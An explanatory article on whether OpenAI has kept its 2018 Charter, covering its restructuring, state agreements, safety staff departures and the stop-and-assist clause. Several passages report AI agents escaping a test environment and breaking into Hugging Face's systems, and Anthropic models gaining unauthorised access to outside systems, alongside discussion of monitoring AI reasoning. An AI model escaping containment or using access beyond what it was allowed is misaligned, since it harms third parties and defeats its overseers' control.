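# Has OpenAI kept to its 2018 Charter? The critics' case and OpenAI's defence

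## What does the 2018 Charter promise, and who can hold OpenAI to it?

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making arm in 2019. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the structure it adopted when it reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, formerly OpenAI, Inc., is now the OpenAI Foundation. The business that builds and sells the models is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must consider the interests of society as well as those of its shareholders. Its board decides how to weigh the two, as an article in Claims Journal (2026) points out. The Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group's stock and appoints its directors.

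In April 2018, a year before it had a profit-making arm, OpenAI published a one-page statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, which is still on its website. Former employees and campaign groups say that OpenAI has broken the Charter's promises. OpenAI says it keeps them by selling products, raising capital and staying at the frontier of AI.

### The text

OpenAI opens the Charter with its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI will try to build AGI itself, but will also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. The Charter then sets out commitments under four headings. Some are specific enough for an outsider to check against OpenAI's conduct, while others state an aim.

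| Heading | An outsider could check | States an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | Act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders; avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | Use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all; owe the primary duty to humanity |
| Long-term safety | Drop out of the contest and help a rival instead, if that rival is "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and nears AGI first | Do the research needed to make AGI safe; spread that research across the field |
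| Technical leadership | Be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | Lead in areas that fit the mission |
| Cooperative orientation | Provide public goods, such as published research | Cooperate with other institutions; help create a global community |

Even the left-hand commitments leave room for argument. Anyone can look up which directors own shares in OpenAI's suppliers, but OpenAI promised to "diligently act to minimize" conflicts, which only commits it to making an effort. The commitment to safety research is even harder to check. An outsider can count papers, staff and computing power, but nobody knows how much research it would take to make AGI safe, so no count can show that OpenAI has done enough.

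The promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it is the most precise in the Charter. OpenAI gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. But it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names nobody to decide whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it is to building AGI.

The Charter lacks several things that people attribute to it. It mentions neither "profit" nor "nonprofit", though it says OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources". It does not commit OpenAI to releasing its models or code openly. OpenAI was publishing most of its research in 2018, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this and to make sharing work on safety, policy and standards more important. The Charter sets no minimum share of staff or money for safety, and it does not promise that OpenAI will halt its own work if that work becomes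 dangerous. It obliges OpenAI to stop competing only if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first.

This is why both sides can quote the Charter. Critics of OpenAI's pace can point to its worry about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Defenders can cite the next section, where OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Both sides can also quote the paragraph on money, where OpenAI expects to gather large resources but promises to limit the conflicts of interest that large investments tend to bring.

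OpenAI mostly did not say which clause of the Charter takes priority when two conflict, but it gave two partial answers. Its primary duty is to humanity, so investors must rank lower, and its commitment to technical leadership gives way when a suitable rival is about to reach AGI. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the reorganisation, argues that this second clause separates building AGI from making sure that AGI goes well, and that OpenAI's mission is the latter. The Charter's opening lines support that reading, because they allow OpenAI to fulfil its mission through someone else's success. But they also support OpenAI's preference for building AGI itself, which they list first.

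### The mission statement in the tax filings

Much of the public argument about OpenAI's "changed mission" concerns the mission statements in its tax returns rather than the Charter. American charities briefly describe their mission each year on a tax return called Form 990. The software developer Simon Willison collected OpenAI's statements for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026). He notes that they carry some legal weight, because the tax authority can use them to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose.

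In 2016 OpenAI gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in whatever way would probably do humanity the most good, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans and capabilities openly. In the 2018 form it cut the passage on openness. In the 2021 form its goal changed from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely", so the goal became building AI "that safely benefits humanity". In the 2024 form it cut the statement to one sentence, on ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

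The removal of "safely" drew the most attention. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, noticed it first. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes his view that the changes signal that OpenAI gives profit a higher priority than safety. Gioino also writes that every earlier filing contained the word, but in the texts that Willison collected, it appears only in the forms for 2022 and 2023. The forms before 2022 all referred to "safe" AI instead. Gioino also quotes OpenAI's explanation that its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

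None of this changed the Charter. Apart from the definition of AGI, the mission sentence left on the 2024 tax form is the same as the one OpenAI put at the top of the Charter six years earlier. The Charter's next sentence still commits OpenAI to attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI". The edit therefore brought the form's wording closer to the Charter's. The charge that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission", made on *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades OpenAI's first year under its new structure, is a fair description of the form but not of the Charter.

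The other phrase OpenAI dropped gives better grounds for complaint. For eight years in a row, OpenAI told the tax authority that it was not constrained by a need for financial return, then stopped saying so. Its written promise about profit appears in those statements because the Charter never contained one.

A third document, the certificate of incorporation, has the most legal force. It is the filing that creates a Delaware corporation and states its purpose, and lawyers often call it a "charter" too. The nonprofit and the company each have one. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend the part of its certificate that states its mission, but no such requirement protects the 2018 Charter.

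OpenAI (2026) lists five newer principles in its June public policy agenda and says they guide its work. It had published them separately in April 2026, and the Charter remained online.

### From voluntary statement to agreement

The Charter was a voluntary statement until October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, not to oppose its reorganisation. Both secured conditions in return.

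The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page agreement, deals with the Charter in one sentence of paragraph 4. The company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This sentence requires the company to publish the Charter, but mentions using its principles only when describing the document. On a strict reading, OpenAI satisfies the paragraph by keeping the Charter online.

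There is a case for reading more into the sentence. It appears in a list of "Representations" under the words "It is therefore agreed", and the attorney general made his position conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. If the company did not intend to use the principles, it gave California a false description of its plans.

Delaware's wording is stronger. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice says it secured a commitment that the company will have the same mission as the nonprofit, which includes "using the principles" in the Charter to carry it out. Not For Private Gain interprets the agreements as a whole as requiring the company to adopt the Charter, and cites a lawyer in the Delaware office who called the Charter one of the key concessions. Together, the two documents make it hard for OpenAI to argue that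 the Charter is only of historical interest. California's paragraph alone would be a weak basis for forcing the company to act on any particular clause.

It is weaker still because nothing in the California agreement fixes the Charter's wording. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to changing the company's mission or moving its headquarters out of California, but the notice requirement doesn't list rewriting the Charter. OpenAI could try to soften a clause and keep publishing the Charter at the same web address, and California would then have to argue that paragraph 4 meant the October 2025 version.

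Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but also accepts that the promise to stop and assist would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation. The certificate did not include it in November 2025.

### Who can enforce it

The California agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement gives employees, customers, rival laboratories and members of the public no right to sue. The company is not a named party either, so California's direct claim is against the nonprofit, which would have to use its control over the company.

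Delaware's attorney general can also go to court over the Charter's duty to humanity. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the state's Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The claim, however, would be that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their duties, and the Charter would serve as evidence of what those duties involve.

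Inside OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board has the clearest power. It can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a company director. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter testified at a 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board.

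The committee is responsible for the safety and security of models as OpenAI develops and releases them. That covers much of the Charter's section on safety but very little of the rest. On any natural reading, the committee's responsibilities don't include conflicts of interest or the publication of research.

It is unclear whether the directors could consider investors' losses when deciding whether to keep the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Both states require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide "safety and security issues". OpenAI put the promise under the heading of long-term safety, but the directors may weigh the enormous cost to investors if a decision to stop competing counts as business strategy rather than a safety issue. OpenAI has not published how it interprets the phrase, and Not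 For Private Gain has asked it to disclose the contract language that would settle the question.

The rule also lends some support to Ebrahim's worry about the missing word, because directors must decide safety questions by the mission alone, and the short version of the mission does not mention safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's fuller description adds "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The Charter also connects the mission to safety, so it matters in practice whether OpenAI has adopted it or merely posted it.

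California has since sued OpenAI on other legal grounds. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On November 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both OpenAI's Foundation and its company. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its first page, the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses of any kind. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He also accuses it of stonewalling his investigation, a little over a year after it agreed to give his office timely information about its operations.

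OpenAI rejects this. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The deception claim matters for the Charter however the case ends, because it treats a company's voluntary assurances as statements that can mislead people and does not depend on paragraph 4. It would suit specific assurances, such as a statement that OpenAI monitors its models during testing, but most of the Charter is probably too general for it.

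### The yearly report

Paragraph 17 of the California agreement also requires the company to issue "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but it is unclear whether OpenAI met that date. In September, Not For Private Gain was still waiting for the report and published eight topics it wanted covered. One was whether OpenAI still stands by its promise to stop and assist, and how it has prepared for when that promise might apply.

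OpenAI's duty is to report on the mission, and paragraph 17 does not mention the Charter, so a report could satisfy it without discussing any of the Charter's commitments. The rival laboratory Anthropic (2026) has published a public benefit report that measures progress "toward our charter", its term for a one-sentence statement of purpose. Anthropic divides that purpose into five goals, assesses itself on each, and gives the closing commentary to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern it. OpenAI would have more to check in a similar report, because its Charter has four headings and a stated trigger for standing aside.

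## What do the departures of safety staff show about the promise to make AGI safe?

In the Charter's section on long-term safety, OpenAI commits to doing "the research required to make AGI safe" and to spreading that research across the field. The people OpenAI hired to do that research could see how seriously the company took it. Many have left since early 2024, and several have said publicly that OpenAI didn't take it seriously enough. OpenAI has responded that the work continues in other teams.

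### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team had about 20 people and was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act on human goals and values). OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to work on the problem over the next four years. The Charter gives no such figure for its commitment to safety. An article in the legal publication Lawfare calls the promise substantial for a company whose main expense is computing power.

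OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, in May 2024, when both its leaders left. Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power it was promised, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Someone from the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of that power. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to the newsletter Tech Brew.

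The wording of the promise gives OpenAI a partial defence. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which is much less than a fifth of what it has now. The four years run until mid-2027, and the promise did not require OpenAI to spend the computing power evenly. OpenAI could say that other teams are using the rest, but it would have to publish figures for anyone to believe that. If the New Yorker's numbers are right, OpenAI was far behind an even schedule when it broke up the team.

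### Leike's charges and OpenAI's reply

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on 17 May 2024, which Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes at length. He made four complaints:

- He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and they had finally reached a breaking point.
- His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.
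- OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. He listed security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, robustness against deliberate attacks, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society, and doubted that OpenAI was on course to get them right.
- For some years OpenAI had let its safety culture and procedures take "a backseat to shiny products".

People usually quote the last complaint, but it is mostly about how OpenAI ran itself, and the Charter doesn't promise any particular culture. The complaint about computing power bears directly on the research clause and is the best supported, because later press reports agree with it. Leike knew more about the company's priorities than almost anyone outside its leadership, but his view of them calls for some caution because his team would have gained from the change he wanted.

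Sutskever, by contrast, wrote in his farewell post that he was confident the AGI OpenAI built would be "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on 18 May. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints their statement in full. They said OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI, called for international governance early, and helped found the science of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks. They also pointed to the work done to release GPT-4 safely and to what OpenAI had since learned from its use. They said future systems would need "an enormous amount of foundational work", including on how people can supervise AI whose work they can't easily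 check. They didn't know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releasing such systems, and wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

Altman and Brockman accepted delay for the sake of safety, which answers Leike's charge about products fairly directly. But they didn't mention computing power or the 2023 promise, or say why the team had closed. On research, they said only in general terms that OpenAI would keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales".

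OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company. Even if it did, the research may be worse off. A team with its own leaders and a promised budget can resist when a product group wants its machines, while a few researchers inside a larger group probably can't. But alignment researchers who work next to the people training the models may find it easier to get their methods used.

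Later that month OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee described in the previous section. Its first members included Altman and five senior staff. By April 2025 Altman had left the committee and, Obsolete found, only two of the five staff were still in the same or similar jobs. The committee reviews safety decisions and doesn't do research, so it addresses Leike's complaint about processes but not his complaint about computing power.

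### Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance and resigned in April 2024, a month before Leike. He told Vox he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. He gradually lost trust in its leaders and came to think this wouldn't happen.

Employees who left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement risked losing a lot of money. OpenAI paid many employees largely in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Their joining papers said they had to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose the units, including those they had already earned. A general release is usually a waiver of legal claims, but the document OpenAI gave departing staff also barred them from criticising the company, with no end date, and from revealing that the agreement existed. OpenAI could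 also exclude former staff from the sales events where they could turn their units into cash.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth, and that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him.

After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised. He said he hadn't known about the threat to earned equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken such equity back and never would. At first he only invited worried former staff to contact him. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the ban on criticism, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

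Until then, a former employee's silence was weak evidence of what they thought. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. Six months later, after the release, he signed a public letter with Kokotajlo saying that they had lost trust in OpenAI. Friendly farewells from that period, including Sutskever's, are also weak evidence, because outsiders can't know which of them the writers would have worded differently had they been free to. Silence since mid-2024 is somewhat better evidence of contentment, although former staff still have duties of confidentiality and many presumably still own shares.

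In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the companies to give up agreements that ban criticism and to let staff take concerns about risk to boards, regulators and independent experts. Kokotajlo also called the race to build AGI reckless in an interview with The New York Times.

In August 2024 Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI four months earlier, gave the figures that people still cite most often. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there. He described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. His figures are rough estimates, but they fit the public record. Goldman names ten people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and Todor Markov (who later gave a declaration in court about OpenAI's restructuring). Kokotajlo,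 Saunders and the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov had also left by then. That makes 14, which matches the drop from 30 to 16, though Kokotajlo may not have counted exactly the same people.

OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. It gave no headcount of its own. Kokotajlo conceded that some Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and that he still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI.

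Kokotajlo also said there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. This charge has had less attention than the headcount, but it fits the Charter's wording more closely. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, also gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving that October. If Kokotajlo and Brundage are right, OpenAI was restricting the kind of work that it had said in the Charter would probably become more important to share.

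Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote their letter about SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the two said that the company's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* quotes them as saying that they had joined to make OpenAI's systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly". Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had abandoned a plan from 2022, under which AI companies would test for long-term risks, make voluntary commitments and let lawmakers use these as a template. OpenAI didn't promise in the Charter to support any law, so opposing the bill didn't break it. The letter matters more as a statement by two insiders, one of whom had been willing to lose most of his wealth to be free to make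 it.

Some prominent researchers thought at the time that this mattered little. Goldman reports that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the talk of AI threatening humanity overhyped. OpenAI can't easily use that defence, because it wrote the Charter on the assumption that making AGI safe takes research.

### Exits after the summer of 2024

OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team when he left and moved its members to other departments. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. Lilian Weng, who led work on safety, left in November. Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, complained that the culture had changed since key colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

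OpenAI also moved safety staff without announcing it. In July 2024, it reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the head of the Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a health care team. OpenAI said it had put safety decisions under one internal group, whose chair changes every year, and spread the testing work across several teams. Another former employee said that even from inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

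### Robinson's resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson's resignation in autumn 2026 is harder to attribute to a dispute over one team's budget. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that in three and a half years at OpenAI he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging when a model is dangerous, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October.

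Robinson criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing one system after another and fixing problems as they appear in use. Altman and Brockman had defended much the same idea in 2024, when they wrote of the need for "a very tight feedback loop". Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI agents from breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers plan slowly and build in layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but said the company "sprints from one launch to the next", as quoted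 in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

The essay is mostly about how carefully OpenAI builds and releases models, but Robinson also warned, in a point relevant to the research clause, that AI's capabilities were growing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment. If so, OpenAI could be doing a good deal of safety research and still not have "the research required" by the time it needs it.

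OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. That same week, it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. Some online commenters were cynical about Robinson's motives. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, quotes a demand that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold. The demand is fair, but shareholdings have no bearing on whether trial and error is still safe.

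Two days before the essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three disputed this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each gave a different account of what had happened:

- Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
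- Wang said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with several companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

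Wang's account and the quotation from OpenAI's first statement come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers. Korbak's account comes from *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The report also gives OpenAI's second statement, in which the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it can't do its work without a high degree of trust. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

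OpenAI hasn't said what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, took roughly this view, according to 爱范儿. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but he said the type of information was crucial to whether such a damaging step was justified. It's also possible that the researchers broke a rule and that the rule was too strict for people whose work involved outside evaluators.

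Dismissals differ from resignations as evidence because they reflect the company's judgement, not the employee's. If Balesni's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed him for contacts that were part of spreading safety research across the field, which OpenAI commits to in the second half of the Charter's clause. The three also fear that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissal has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, later silence from staff will again be hard to interpret.

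### How much the departures prove

After the Superalignment team closed, an article in Lawfare said the best explanation "would seem" to be that OpenAI "is no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". A good deal of evidence supports this. The people who left knew the company from the inside, at least one risked a fortune to speak, and they made similar complaints in 2024 and 2026 although they worked on different things. But people gave varied reasons for leaving or for giving up a safety role, which a count of departures doesn't show.

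| Who | When | Main reason given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | A new project of personal meaning |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI's priorities, including computing power for safety |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | A personal wish to concentrate on alignment research |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish |
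| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Spring 2025 (changed jobs within OpenAI) | A return to hands-on technical work |
| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| David Robinson | October 2026 | Too little care in the rush between launches |

Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work after Leike, is the most awkward case for the critics. Goldman lists him among those who left, but he wrote at the time that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, and that its leaders had been committed to investing in it. That contradicts Leike's account from three months earlier. Support may have improved after Leike left, or the two may have wanted different amounts of it.

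Both men went to Anthropic, a competitor, to work on safety. Their choice counts against OpenAI in one way, because they still wanted to work at a leading AI company but thought another one was a better place for this work. It also means that the research went on elsewhere. Helping others to succeed can fulfil OpenAI's mission, but the company promised to do safety research itself, and it can't take credit for what its former staff do at Anthropic. Schulman didn't stay there long, and joined a start-up in February 2025.

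Anthropic loses safety researchers too. Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026, the same week that Hitzig left OpenAI, and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", Tech Brew (2026) reported. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced his exit from OpenAI in January 2025, was worried about a race across the whole industry, according to Fortune (2025). Some of the reasons people leave are therefore probably common to all the leading labs. Without comparable figures from the other labs, it's hard to say how much worse OpenAI's losses are.

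Kokotajlo's count of who had left and who remained is also a poor measure of research, because it shows little about what the remaining staff produced or whom OpenAI hired afterwards. Computing power is a better measure of priorities. The reports support the conclusion that in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI gave research on controlling very advanced AI far less computing power than it had promised. This is narrower than Lawfare's conclusion.

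OpenAI has continued to do some of this research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, and said in 2026 that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Two days later, as Koch points out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it says in its own documentation is harder to monitor. The Charter's research clause covers Pachocki's paper, but it doesn't require OpenAI to hold a model back because of the results of such research.

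## Has OpenAI joined the race that the Charter warned against?

In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any rival that met certain conditions, because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Critics now say that OpenAI is racing and that it has dropped the promise. These charges need different evidence, because OpenAI could race for years without breaking the promise if no rival met the conditions.

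Few people deny that there is a race. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) says the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) also blames their split for a race-like dynamic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. He didn't think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

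Racing doesn't in itself break the Charter, which says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge. OpenAI can't stay there without competing. It matters more whether the company has left enough time for precautions.

### Applying the stop-and-assist clause to Anthropic

The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped competing rests on the Charter's typical trigger for doing so, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's leaders now expect AGI sooner than that. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, works at the frontier and presents itself as safety-minded. If its chance of success is as good as OpenAI's, the trigger has been met. The argument is strong on timing but weaker on the other conditions.

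OpenAI never defined **"value-aligned"**. The natural meaning is that a rival shares OpenAI's aim of AGI that benefits everyone, and OpenAI would find it awkward to say that Anthropic doesn't. In September 2026 Sam Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had by then been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

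Anthropic's own staff disagree about whether the company is safety-conscious. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about extinction. Axios reports that he thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Anthropic's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after a test accidentally ran without proper containment.

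Anthropic qualifies as "safety-conscious" if the term means taking the danger seriously, and Hubinger's frankness is evidence that the company does. On Pachocki's account, no lab qualifies if the term means knowing how to build AGI safely. The word "conscious" fits the first meaning better, but OpenAI's directors could reasonably want more than good intentions before OpenAI helped a competitor.

**Close to AGI before OpenAI.** This condition is the hardest to show, because outsiders can compare only the models on sale, not the ones each company is still training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and called it a "generational leap". Five days later, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would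 call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, OpenAI is probably level with Anthropic or ahead of it.

The wording is also ambiguous. The promise applies if a rival "comes close to building AGI before we do", which could mean before OpenAI comes close or before OpenAI builds AGI. A race in which both labs are equally close triggers the promise only under the second reading. The first reading is more natural, but it leaves out the situation OpenAI said it was worried about, in which two labs are side by side and neither can slow down.

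The Charter says a typical trigger for OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start assisting it "might be" a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI doesn't have to accept a rival's forecast. But if Altman thinks OpenAI is months from AGI, he can hardly give Anthropic, which has similar models, less than an even chance of building it within two years. He could still point out that "might be" doesn't make these odds a fixed threshold.

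OpenAI also decides whether each of the four conditions is met, and the law may make the promise hard to keep. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. They allege, based on public statements, that the companies agreed to slow AI down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. An agreement to stop competing with Anthropic would presumably be easier to challenge. OpenAI could stop without an agreement, but the Charter's plan was to work out the details with the rival.

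On this evidence, Anthropic meets the timing condition and probably the one on values, but its safety record is open to dispute and nobody has shown that it is ahead. OpenAI's failure to stop competing is therefore not a clear breach. OpenAI's silence about the promise is easier to criticise. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found "little public indication" of how OpenAI now regards it.

OpenAI's earlier statements are more helpful. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) described the clause as being about helping other organisations to advance safety "instead of racing with them". It also said that the most advanced labs might one day need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". None of these statements explains how OpenAI would decide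 when to apply the clause.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles under Altman's name. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It differs from the Charter on several points that matter for racing.

| Subject | The Charter | *Our principles* |
|---|---|---|
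| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and help it, on certain conditions | Not mentioned |
| Unsolved safety problems | Do the research; avoid a late race | Expects to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further" |
| Staying at the cutting edge | Necessary for influence over AGI's effects | Not stated as a principle |
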